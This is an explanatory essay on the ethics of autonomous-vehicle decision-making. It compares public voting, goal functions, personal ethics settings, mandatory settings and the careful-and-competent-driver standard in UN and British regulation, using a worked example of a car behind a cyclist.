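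The table uses three invented voters to illustrate how this would work in the cyclist case. The first three columns of numbers give each voter's penalties for one expected serious injury to the cyclist per 100,000 passes, for ten seconds of delay, and for crossing the solid line. The last three give each option's total penalty, and the option with the lowest total wins.

| Voter | Cyclist's risk | Delay | Crossing | Follow | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
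|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen cyclist | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | **9.5** |
| Stickler for rules | 5 | 0 | 7 | **2.5** | 12.5 | 12 |
| Commuter | 2 | 2 | 4 | 13 | **5** | 7 |
| Average | 5 | 1 | 4 | **8.5** | 12.5 | 9.5 |

With the averaged weights, the penalty for following the cyclist is 5 × 0.5 for the cyclist's risk plus 1 × 6 for the minute's delay, or 8.5. Each voter prefers a different option, and the car follows the cyclist.

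The choice of voting rule can still matter, even though Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the common rules would all accept the option with the best average score. Their proof concerns votes that the combined model generates after averaging. In a direct vote among these three people, crossing the line would beat each of the other options by two to one. Averaging favours following because it counts how strongly people prefer each option. The stickler prefers following to crossing by 9.5 points, while the other two prefer crossing by a combined 6.5 points.

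A system like this does well on two of the tests for a moral reference. It always gives a verdict, and a car can calculate a few weighted sums almost instantly. However, its designers intended it as a last resort, for dilemmas that no technical measure can avoid and the law does not resolve. Using it for routine conflicts would extend it well beyond crashes, to cases such as a car behind a cyclist, where the car can lawfully wait and the designers' scheme would never use the voters' judgements.

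### When the majority keeps winning

Cyclists are a minority in many places, so they have reason to worry about a rule that averages everybody's preferences. Feffer and colleagues examined what happens to minorities in a simplified population of two groups, each with a single shared set of weights. If $\theta_A$ stands for the majority's weights, $\theta_D$ for the minority's and $\alpha$ for the minority's share of the population, the combined weights point in the direction of

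$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_D$$

The angle between $\theta_A$ and $\theta_D$ measures how much the groups disagree. At 90 degrees, they disagree on half of all pairs of options. A minority of 30% then gets its way in about 26% of the disputed cases, slightly less than its share. At 150 degrees, the figure falls to about 13%, so the minority loses influence as the disagreement grows.

Dishonest answers make this worse. The majority can exaggerate its views, away from the minority's, until the average matches what it really wants. Feffer and colleagues show that whenever the two groups reach an equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. People do not have to conspire for this to happen, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and which way the average leans. For instance, if drivers knew that cyclists had asked for very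 wide gaps, they could claim not to care about gaps at all.

The alternatives also have problems. Taking the median of each weight removes the individual's incentive to lie, but in the two-group model the majority always wins, even if everybody is honest. Following the preferences of one randomly chosen person gives minorities their fair share on average and makes lying pointless, but few people would accept a lottery as the basis for traffic ethics. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) explores a less drastic method, which builds one preference model per country from the Moral Machine data and lets the models vote over a long series of decisions, using rules meant to give each voter proportionate influence.

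Taking turns is less attractive on the road than when a group is choosing restaurants, because a cyclist whom a car squeezes past on Monday gains little from knowing that the cyclists' view will prevail on Tuesday. A better reply for defenders of public judgement is that democracies already limit majority rule by protecting individual rights. A cap on the risk to any one person would protect cyclists in the same way. But somebody has to justify the cap, and they cannot do so solely by appealing to a vote that the cap is supposed to restrain.

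### Goal functions that society can revise

Developers could also write society's expectations down directly. Reed and colleagues build on Aliman and Kester's idea of an ethical goal function, a mathematical statement of the values that should guide a system's behaviour. A vehicle would have to choose the actions that best satisfy it. The function resembles a planner's cost function, except that the public helps to determine its content.

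In this view, people have to construct the function, because a vehicle cannot learn it from examples of driving. Crashes are too rare for any dataset to cover them all, examples don't show why a manoeuvre was right, and a system that only imitates them cannot justify its behaviour to a court. The function could differ from place to place and change with people's expectations. Manufacturers could still offer sportier or gentler driving modes within its limits. A government agency would oversee the process, so citizens who disliked the results could express this by voting.

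The Ethical Roads project tried to find out what such a function should contain for a self-driving city bus. Reed and colleagues analysed 1,502 responses to an online survey and held two workshops with 15 people in total. They identified five "red lines" with broad support: the vehicles should improve road safety, operate within a clear legal framework, take no risks to save time or money, protect all road users equally, and share data with parties such as insurers and the police, subject to privacy law. Opinions on many other topics differed so much that the researchers judged agreement on a mathematical description impossible.

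Even the red lines are much too imprecise to serve as a formula. "Protect all road users equally" might mean that every injury counts the same, in which case the car should follow the cyclist, because that has the lowest total risk. It might also mean that everyone should face the same risk. Crossing the line would achieve this, with an expected 1 injury per 100,000 passes for each of the three people involved.

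The results also depended on how the researchers asked. They estimated how much people cared about eight values, including legality and safety, from responses to survey statements that they had classed as for or against each value. Legality scored low, apparently because some statements set traffic rules against avoiding a collision or letting an ambulance through, but it came third when workshop participants ranked the values themselves. The researchers suggest future simulations in which people watch a vehicle pull out into a gap in traffic. The gap would shrink or grow with their answers until it reached a size the community found acceptable. This could at least supply the numbers that a goal function needs.

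### Testing public attitudes against theories

Savulescu and colleagues think public attitudes should influence policy only after careful examination. Their procedure, collective reflective equilibrium, adapts Rawls's method of moral reasoning, in which a person adjusts judgements about cases and general principles until they fit together. In the collective version, the public supplies the judgements, and policymakers look for a fit between these judgements and competing principles without relying on their own intuitions.

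Policymakers first screen the data by discarding answers that change with the order or wording of the questions, checking that the sample represents the population and, where they can, comparing what people say with what they do. Citizens' juries may then discuss the issues in depth. After that, a group of experts and laypeople tests the remaining attitudes against the main ethical theories. An attitude that fits several theories has a strong claim to shape policy, while one that conflicts with nearly all of them drops out, however popular it is.

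Savulescu and colleagues tried the procedure on some of the Moral Machine's results. The preference for saving more lives passes because it fits both utilitarianism and Rawls's idea of a choice behind a veil of ignorance. The preference for saving women over men fails because neither of these theories nor Kant's ethics supports it.

This is a good answer to the fear that following the public means following its prejudices. It also gives the public real influence where reasonable theories disagree. But Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no set method for handling attitudes that some theories support and others reject, which is where a regulator most needs help. The screening also involves moral judgement. For example, many people would save a non-disabled person before a disabled one, and whether policymakers should discard this preference as a bias depends on disputed claims about disability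 and well-being.

### From what people prefer to what is right

Value alignment researchers use "values" in two senses, as Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) note in *Taking Principles Seriously*. The word can mean what people happen to prefer, which a machine can learn by observing them, or principles that somebody can defend with reasons. One camp therefore wants machines to learn human preferences from data, and the other wants programmers to give machines explicit ethical rules.

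Kim and colleagues object to relying on preferences alone because purely factual premises can't establish a moral conclusion. If 90% of drivers would squeeze past a cyclist, it doesn't follow that squeezing past is right. Kim and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and repeated their racist and misogynistic remarks. A developer could close the logical gap by adding the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever those are. But the developer would then have to defend that premise, and Tay's remarks show how difficult that would be.

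Supporters of public judgement can argue from a better premise, that people who must live under a shared rule should have a say in it. Because this is a moral claim, the argument no longer derives a duty from facts alone. However, it shows only that the public's choice is legitimate, not that it is right, just as a fair election can produce a bad law. Savulescu and colleagues add that intuitions that survive screening, particularly if many cultures share them, provide some evidence of what is right, although further argument can overturn it.

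The hybrid approach that Kim and colleagues propose gives the two kinds of values separate jobs. Ethical principles supply a test that an action must pass, and data supply only the facts needed to apply it. They use three principles, the first of which asks whether a person's reasons for acting would still make sense if everyone with those reasons did the same. In their notation, agent $a$ may do $A$ for reasons $C$ only if

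$$\Diamond_a P\big(\forall x\,(C(x) \Rightarrow_x A(x)) \wedge C(a) \wedge A(a)\big)$$

$P$ means that something is physically possible, and $\Diamond_a$ means that $a$ can rationally believe it. The expression in brackets describes a world in which everybody, including $a$, acts on these reasons while the reasons still apply to $a$. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren on every trip, emergency or not, because it saves time. If all ambulance drivers did this, other motorists might learn to ignore sirens, which would then save no time. Whether motorists would react this way is a factual question that a survey or traffic data can answer. If they would, the driver's policy is wrong, even if most people approve of it.

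The second principle requires an action to produce at least as much total benefit as any alternative that passes the other tests. Public expectations matter here because they affect an action's results. Pushing into a stream of traffic may be safe where drivers expect it, but may cause a crash elsewhere. The third principle forbids interfering with other people's ethically acceptable plans without their informed consent.

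Kim and colleagues apply this last principle to a pedestrian who runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Failing to brake would be incompatible with whatever the pedestrian plans to do next. Braking is compatible with the following driver's plans because that driver might avoid a collision, even if this is unlikely. The car should therefore brake.

This verdict seems right, but the reasoning treats a likely collision as no interference at all. By the same logic, squeezing past a cyclist is acceptable because the cyclist will probably be unhurt. The principle therefore gives little guidance on routine conflicts, where nearly every harm is improbable, and decisions about them depend mostly on comparing total benefits.

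A defender of public judgement can also ask who chose these three principles. Kim and colleagues do not defend them at length, and acknowledge that a different rule, such as maximin, could replace maximising total benefit. They can fairly reply that a stated principle is easier for anyone to examine and criticise than a prejudice hidden in survey data. But a regulator would still have to persuade the public to accept the principles, which raises the question of legitimacy again.

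### Moral choices inside the procedure

Combining people's judgements appeals to many researchers because it seems to avoid taking sides in moral disputes. Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that it only moves the moral choices to the design of the process. Somebody must still decide whose views count, how to represent and weigh them, and which procedure should combine them.

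Each of these decisions can change the result for the three voters behind the cyclist without changing what any of them thinks about cyclists, delay or the law. If a second commuter with the same weights joins them, the average favours crossing the line. The average also favours crossing if the survey never mentions that the line is solid, because the average penalty for crossing then falls from 9.5 to 5.5. A direct vote favours crossing even with the same voters and questions, as shown above.

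Better mathematics cannot remove the problem entirely. Baum and Slavkovik cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings can meet three reasonable conditions at once: respecting unanimous preferences, not letting one person dictate the outcome, and ranking two options without regard to what people think of a third. Designers have to give up at least one condition, and which one matters least is a moral question.

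Baum and Slavkovik want designers to state their assumptions openly and keep them subject to challenge and revision, but they do not conclude that designers should stop consulting the public. A supporter of public judgement can accept this and point out that choosing an ethical theory involves similar decisions, usually made by fewer people. The argument defeats the claim that a vote is morally neutral, but the case for giving people a say in the risks they bear does not depend on that claim.

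### What the public would have to be asked

The Ethical Roads survey included a situation close to the cyclist case. Reed and colleagues asked whether a self-driving bus should refuse to cross double white lines to overtake a cyclist riding at 14 mph (about 23 km/h), even if it was holding up traffic. Average agreement that it should not break the rules was 7.7 on a scale from 0 to 10. People gave an average of 3.4 when asked whether they would be happy for a late bus to take more risks to catch up. The first answer counts against crossing the line and the second against squeezing past, so the car should stay behind the cyclist.

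This verdict is provisional because the survey question left out most of what makes the case difficult, including how long the wait would be, how many people were stuck behind the bus and how dangerous each manoeuvre was. Someone who opposes crossing the line might change their mind on learning that the likely alternative was a bus squeezing past within its lane, which on the figures used here is two and a half times as dangerous for the cyclist. Some workshop participants also thought a bus must take some risks at a busy junction or it would never get out, so the public's opposition to trading safety for time is not absolute.

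To judge the case properly, a regulator would need to know how much waiting time people think a car would have to save to justify one more serious injury, and whether their answer changes when the injured person is a cyclist who gains nothing from the time saved. The regulator would also have to decide whether to survey the people who use that road or the whole country, and would need to report cyclists' answers separately. If most drivers would squeeze past after a minute and most cyclists object, averaging their answers won't give the cyclists a reason to accept the result.

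## The case for letting the passenger choose

A public vote, however fair, overrides the passengers who disagree with its result. Human drivers now make many of these decisions themselves. One hangs back behind a cyclist and another overtakes at once, and within the law each decides how much danger to accept and how much to impose on others. If a company or a state makes these decisions in advance, drivers lose that power and some of their responsibility for how they treat other people.

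The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life* compares the car's designer to a doctor. Doctors generally let a patient with cancer decide whether to have chemotherapy, because the patient has to live with the result. By the same reasoning, a designer who decides whether a car should sacrifice its passenger is guilty of "paternalism by design".

The comparison works well for passengers who want to take a risk on themselves, but badly for those who want protection at someone else's expense, since one patient's chemotherapy does not endanger other patients. Someone who would rather hit a wall than a child therefore has a strong claim that the car should respect this choice. Autonomy also involves more than control of the car. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* distinguishes control over driving tasks from the freedom to pursue a good life, and automation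 can reduce one while increasing the other. A blind passenger, for example, could not drive anyway and gains the freedom to travel alone.

### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) presents the best-known design for a personal ethics setting, a control that lets the owner or passenger choose how the vehicle weighs lives and risks. The knob has three positions. An altruist car always sacrifices its passenger to save others, an egoist car always protects its passenger, and an impartial car counts every life equally and minimises deaths. If only outsiders' lives are at stake, the knob has no effect and the car kills as few people as possible.

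Real crashes involve probabilities, so the knob also has a continuous version. The passenger's life gets a weight $x$ between 0 and 1, and an outsider's life gets $1-x$. If swerving endangers the passenger and staying on course endangers the outsider, the car compares

$$x \, p_{\text{passenger}} \quad \text{with} \quad (1-x)\, p_{\text{outsider}}$$

where each $p$ is that person's chance of dying, and picks the option with the lower figure. With $x$ at 0.6, a 50% risk to the passenger scores 0.30 and a 90% risk to the outsider scores 0.36, so the car swerves. If the outsider's risk is only 70%, it scores 0.28 and the car stays on course, although an impartial car would still swerve. With $x$ at 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and leave each legal system to decide how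 much selfishness to allow.

The knob also changes who is legally responsible for the outcome. A driver who kills someone to save their own life can often plead necessity, but a programmer may not be able to, because the programmer is in no danger. A passenger who chose the setting has their own life at stake, so the defence might apply. The defence would protect the passenger from punishment but not from claims for compensation, and insurers would presumably charge more for egoist settings. A manufacturer would be liable if its knob permitted an illegal choice.

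In the cyclist case, the same weights apply to the risk of serious injury. Following the cyclist scores 0.5 at every setting, squeezing past scores $2.5(1-x)$ and crossing the line scores $2-x$. The car squeezes past once $x$ exceeds 0.8, that is, when the passenger's safety counts more than four times as much as the cyclist's. At the fully egoist setting, squeezing past scores zero because it removes the passenger's risk of a collision from behind, and the fivefold increase in the cyclist's risk is given no weight.

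Existing planners may already favor their own passengers, even if no one chose that setting. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, most published planners either measure risk only from their own car's perspective or assume the risk is the same for everyone. A car that cuts in front of a slower vehicle may be in little danger itself while the people in the slower vehicle feel unsafe.

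### Choosing how the car drives

Passengers could instead choose how the car drives from day to day. *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (Himmelreich, 2020) gives the example of unprotected left turns, which cut across oncoming traffic and cause a significant number of injuries across a large fleet. The passenger could choose between a quicker route and one that avoids such turns.

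Choosing a driving style differs from choosing whom to save. An egoist setting would matter only in a crash, which most passengers never experience, whereas a preference for fewer left turns or wider gaps affects every trip, and passengers can see how much time it adds. But driving style still distributes risk among road users. A passenger who avoids left turns accepts a longer trip and makes oncoming drivers safer, while one who asks for brisk overtaking saves time partly by putting cyclists at greater risk. Autonomy is a good argument for letting passengers take the longer route but a poor one for letting them pass cyclists closely, so a regulator could set a minimum standard and let passengers choose anything more cautious.

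Settings of this kind are already on the market. In 2021 Tesla gave its driver-assistance software, which a human must supervise, three profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. Tesla said that in Assertive the car would follow other cars more closely, change lanes more often and possibly roll through stops. After American regulators objected to the rolling stops, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in 2022 to disable them. In 2025 it introduced an even faster profile called Mad Max. The driver chooses the profile, but a shorter following distance also affects the people in the car ahead, who have no say in the setting.

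### The argument for a mandatory setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that free choice would leave even the choosers worse off, and that the state should therefore impose one setting on every car. Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises their example, in which three people travel in two cars and each person is equally likely to be in any seat. Suppose everyone in one of the cars must die. Under a rule that minimises harm, the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own occupants, the pair and the lone traveller are equally likely to die, so the average is 1.5 deaths. Each person's chance of dying is therefore one in three under the common rule and one in two under selfish settings.

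The cyclist case shows why someone might be tempted to choose the selfish setting. Suppose Anna and Ben each travel by car on some days and cycle on others, and each one's car comes up behind the other's bicycle 100,000 times. Each must set their car either to follow the bicycle or to squeeze past it. The table adds up their expected serious injuries as passenger and as cyclist, using the risks given earlier.

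| | Ben's car follows | Ben's car squeezes past |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car follows** | Anna 1, Ben 1 | Anna 3, Ben 0.5 |
| **Anna's car squeezes past** | Anna 0.5, Ben 3 | Anna 2.5, Ben 2.5 |

Anna faces 0.5 fewer injuries if her own car squeezes past, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. But if both cars squeeze past, each of them faces 2.5 injuries instead of 1. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and good intentions may not solve it. Gogoll and Müller, quoted in Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, expect people who start with a considerate setting to notice that selfish drivers are taking advantage of them and eventually switch to a selfish one.

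The argument is sound for Anna and Ben, but only because they take turns. If Anna always drives and Ben always cycles, a rule that makes cars follow raises Anna's risk from 0 to 0.5 and lowers Ben's from 2.5 to 0.5. Fairness to Ben is a good reason for the rule, but Gogoll and Müller can no longer tell Anna that it serves her own interest.

There are also ways to change the incentives without a mandate. *Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles* (Sell, 2023) favours a mandatory setting but mentions higher insurance prices or taxes for selfish cars as another way to encourage cooperation. If a serious injury costs $1 million in compensation, the 2 extra injuries to cyclists from squeezing past would add $20 to the price of each pass. At the same valuation, the passenger's own gain in safety is worth $5, and the minute saved is worth about 33 cents at $20 an hour, so most passengers would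 wait. This depends on insurers knowing which setting caused an injury and on courts awarding full compensation, and rich passengers could still pay to endanger cyclists.

*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* proposes another compromise, in which regulators prescribe the default setting. It draws on research into choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. A default would help if passengers rarely changed it, but Anna would still gain an advantage by changing hers.

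Bracanović rejects both personal and mandatory settings, and argues that a selfish setting uses strangers merely as a means to the passenger's survival. A mandatory setting does the same on the state's authority, and also takes moral decisions away from people. Bracanović therefore wants cars to have no rule for choosing one life over another. But even such a car would need a setting for how to weigh distance from a cyclist against the delay of staying behind, and the manufacturer would then choose it.

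### What people approve and what they would buy

Another objection to the mandatory setting is practical, since people might refuse to buy the cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, tested this in six online studies with 1,928 American participants in all. They recruited the participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk in 2015 and paid them 25 cents each. The ratings in the table are on scales that run up to 100.

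| Study | Participants | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Should a car kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians? | 76% thought this more moral |
| 2 | 451 | What if it saves between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number |
| 3 | 259 | Would you buy the car if a relative rode with you? | Median 50 for a protective car, 19 for one that minimised deaths |
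| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points among algorithms? | Killing the passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car under such a law? | Median 59 without the law, 21 with it |

Participants in the third study still rated the sacrifice as moral, on average, when they imagined a relative in the car. They approved of such cars and wanted other people to have them, but were reluctant to buy one. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring the sacrifice could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the adoption of safer vehicles.

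Because crash dilemmas are rare, even a small drop in sales of autonomous vehicles can outweigh the benefit of handling those dilemmas better. Suppose that 100 people a year would die if all cars had human drivers and 10 if all cars were autonomous, and that the law would save one of those 10. If 60% of cars were autonomous and there was no such law, 46 people would die. With the law, the same number would die if the autonomous share fell to about 59.3%.

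Surveys outside the United States found a more complicated split between conscience and self-interest. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people in China about a car whose brakes fail in front of five pedestrians. Participants said whether they would design a car to follow each of four strategies and whether they would buy such a car.

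| Strategy | Would design | Would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Save the greater number | 56% | 44% |
| Minimise the highest risk of death | 58% | 56% |
| Protect the owner | 39% | 42% |
| Protect the owner, otherwise save the greater number | 84% | 77% |

Support for saving the greater number fell by about 12 points when people thought as buyers, as in the American studies, but a purely selfish car was no more popular. The success of the last strategy is puzzling because it differs from the selfish strategy only when everyone in danger is a pedestrian. People may have cared about that difference or preferred a description that sounded less selfish. Sui also presented the strategies in the same order to everyone, with the most popular one last, which could have affected the answers.

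For *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. They asked participants to imagine driverless cars that cost the same as ordinary ones and prevented at least 90% of accidents. In the UK, 55% thought all cars should save the most lives, and 46% would choose that for themselves. In Japan, 55% wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and 57% would choose that for themselves. Only 23% of British and 16% of Japanese participants would choose a car that put its occupants first.

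These figures are evidence against the prediction that nearly everyone would choose a selfish setting if given the choice. However, when participants imagined a young relative who often rode in the car, the share choosing to protect occupants rose to 57% in the UK and 40% in Japan. When the relative was often a pedestrian instead, 50% in the UK and 74% in Japan chose to protect pedestrians. People's preferences evidently depend on whom they picture in danger, so a parent might well turn the knob toward protecting occupants when driving a child to school.

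Mandates made driverless cars less appealing in both countries. Before hearing about the programs, 74% of British and 82% of Japanese participants said they were likely to buy one. That fell to 47% of the British if every car had to protect its occupants, and to 60% of the Japanese if every car had to protect pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues infer that a personal setting would produce the highest sales and so save the most lives. They did not ask people whether they would buy a car with such a setting, but about 77% in the UK and 79% in Japan were willing to buy under at least one of the three mandates, which fits the inference.

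Survey answers about an imaginary purchase are weak evidence of what people will do, particularly when the question describes the passenger's death in detail. The people in all three surveys had also had little or no chance to use a driverless car. A newer paper, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), adapts the American purchase questions but puts them to language models, whose answers cannot show whether human buyers have changed their minds.

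### When companies own the cars

In both the game and the surveys, individuals buy cars and choose their settings. Waymo's passengers instead buy single rides in cars that belong to a fleet, which changes the incentives. If one company ran both Anna's and Ben's cars, it would expect 2 injuries if both followed and 5 if both squeezed past. If it had to pay $1 million for each injury, squeezing past would cost it an extra $15 per pass to save a minute, so it would have a strong reason to wait. A single operator that pays for all the harm it causes therefore avoids the prisoner's dilemma without a mandate.

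The dilemma returns if the company does not pay for all the harm, or if it has rivals. Courts may not hold it liable for every injury that follows a close pass, and passing closely saves time, which lets it sell more rides. Contissa and colleagues warn that market pressure favours cars that put passengers first, because the passenger decides which car to buy or rent. Two robotaxi companies competing for customers would be in much the same position as Anna and Ben. The argument for a common rule still holds, but the rule would apply to a few companies rather than millions of owners.

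The objections to such a rule are also weaker for fleets. A passenger who cannot adjust how a hired car behaves around cyclists loses less control than an owner would, since taxi passengers have never had much say in how the driver overtakes. The rule may also reduce uptake less, because someone who would hesitate to buy a car that might sacrifice a relative can try a ten-minute ride without buying one. None of these surveys asked whether people would do that.

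## The case for the careful and competent human driver

If a few fleet operators need a common rule, one candidate is the rule that already applies to human drivers. Drivers must obey traffic law and take reasonable care not to hurt other people on the road (the duty of care). By this standard, an autonomous vehicle acts rightly when it does what a careful and competent driver would do in its place. British criminal law defines careless driving in almost the same words, as driving that falls below what would be expected of "a competent and careful driver".

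If autonomous vehicles are held to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, nobody has to invent a morality for machines. Legislators passed the traffic rules and can change them, and courts have spent about a century working out what reasonable care means in cases that no legislator foresaw. A cyclist who asks why a car behaved as it did can get an answer that doesn't depend on the manufacturer's moral views. People also know roughly what to expect from a driver who follows the rules, and they stay safe on the road in large part by predicting what others will do.

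### How the duty of care handles dilemmas

Chris Gerdes, an emeritus professor of mechanical engineering at Stanford, developed this argument with collaborators at Ford, which has a policy of always following the law. In an interview with Stanford HAI, Gerdes describes a social contract among drivers, set out in traffic codes, appeal court decisions and jury instructions. The contract's core duty is to follow traffic law except when breaking it is necessary to avoid a collision.

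Gerdes begins with a car that fulfils all the duties a human driver would have. It can face a collision only if somebody else breaks a duty, or if something like a mechanical failure or a falling tree intervenes. When somebody else is at fault, the car must still do everything physically possible to avoid hitting that person, but it may not involve anyone else in the conflict. If a bicycle suddenly enters its lane, the car brakes, and it may cross the centre line if the opposite lane is empty. It may not swerve into an oncoming car on the grounds that its occupants would suffer less than the cyclist.

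This rule would settle some of the cases that divide ethical theories. It would forbid a car with five passengers from mounting the pavement and killing a pedestrian to escape a truck, and it would forbid a car that cannot stop before a crossing from using a waiting motorcyclist as a buffer. The planner would not need to estimate who is most likely to survive, let alone anyone's age. Gerdes thinks such estimates are practically impossible in an emergency, and that a manufacturer whose car killed one person to save five would probably face significant liability.

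The conclusion resembles a deontological constraint, but it rests on what road users can fairly expect of each other rather than on intuitions about killing and letting die. People who follow traffic rules expect to travel safely, so the oncoming driver has a good reason to accept the rule. The cyclist does too, because the cyclist may be in the oncoming driver's position another time.

Gerdes's argument does not fully cover risks to the passenger. Suppose a car's brakes fail and it can either hit pedestrians on a crossing or steer into a wall, probably killing its passenger. None of these people has broken a duty, so a ban on shifting harm to the innocent does not determine what the car should do.

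The ban is also too strict if it covers every risk, however small. Suppose a child runs into the road, and the car can save the child only by exposing an oncoming driver to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a minor injury. Most careful drivers would surely swerve. The law can allow the swerve, because it requires reasonable care rather than the absence of all risk. But somebody then has to compare the child's danger with the driver's, which is the kind of calculation that Gerdes wanted to avoid. The rule is easier to defend when the harm to the third person would be serious, as it is in most trolley cases.

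### From custom to regulation

In June 2026, a UN forum that sets international vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles. The forum voted twice on identical rules because the countries involved belong to two different agreements, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Thirteen countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement.

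Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two agreements have different legal effects. Under the 1958 agreement, a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Under the 1998 agreement, a global technical regulation is only a template, and each country decides whether and how to implement it. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the binding text, UN Regulation No. 185, will count as adopted after six months unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), considers it almost certain that the United States won't copy the template into its own regulations, though it may influence American regulators.

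Both texts require an autonomous vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The draft that Sidley describes adds that the vehicle's driving must not cause a collision, and that the vehicle must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The manufacturer has to present a safety case rather than meet numerical thresholds. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

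Britain has written the same standard into law. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles, which takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it. The principles must aim to make autonomous vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles.

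Parliament chose this wording after years of argument. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) recounts that the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had put forward three possible standards: that a vehicle be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone the Commissions consulted agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about everything else, so the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to the government. When ministers later proposed the competent and careful driver standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

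The choice of standard makes a practical difference. A fleet could be safer overall than the average driver but injure more cyclists than human drivers do, if it prevented enough crashes between cars. A car could avoid being at fault in any accident without allowing for other people's mistakes. A careful driver would slow down for a child near the kerb even though the child has no right to run out.

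### The draft British principles

In June 2026, the department published ten draft principles for consultation. An autonomous vehicle should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road rules
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably and signal its intentions
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk to any group
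7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. suit the territory where it operates, including when developers use data from human drivers.

Most of these describe behaviour because that is how people described careful driving when the Department for Transport asked them. The draft contains no target such as 50% fewer collisions than human drivers, although some respondents wanted one. The department gives several reasons for not setting one. Trials in Britain are too small to show with statistical confidence that a vehicle has met a target. A fair benchmark is hard to choose, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. The minister must also decide whether to authorise a vehicle before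 it has driven enough to produce useful collision figures.

These are good reasons not to make a numerical target a condition of entry, but they don't rule out setting one for later years, when large fleets have built up a record. The Act already requires an annual report on how the vehicles perform. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to the law firm CMS, and by early December the government did not appear to have published its decision. The department plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026).

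### Testing a car against a driver who doesn't exist

The careful and competent driver is hypothetical, so regulators need a way to compare a vehicle with that driver. In May 2026, Britain proposed that the guidance to the UN rules mention two approaches, according to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. One uses a reference driver model, a mathematical model of how an attentive human would react, and the other uses a list of behaviours. A proposed text on the site gives neither approach preference and allows manufacturers to combine them if they explain how they apply the standard. The UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

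A simple reference driver has a reaction time and a braking strength. Its stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the reaction time and $a$ the deceleration. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the reference driver reacts in one second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car travels 13.9 metres before braking and another 13.8 metres while braking. It needs about 28 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian, but at only 22 km/h. A distracted driver who took two seconds to react would hit the pedestrian at the full 50 km/h. An autonomous vehicle that reacted in 0.2 seconds would stop after about 17 metres.

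The model separates crashes that an attentive driver could have prevented from those that such a driver could only have made less severe. Waymo's version, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver whose eyes are always on the developing conflict. No human manages that on every trip, so NIEON is a more demanding benchmark than the average driver.

But a model of this kind covers only what the driver does after the hazard appears, and careful driving begins earlier. At 46 km/h the same reference driver would have stopped in time. If the pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked van near a school, a careful driver might well have been going at 30 km/h. A vehicle could match the model's reactions and still drive too fast for the conditions.

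Respondents to an earlier British call for evidence pointed to a broader alternative, the "speed, space, surprise, consequence" model. Its measurable criteria include adjusting speed to the circumstances and taking account of possible consequences, according to the department's summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026).

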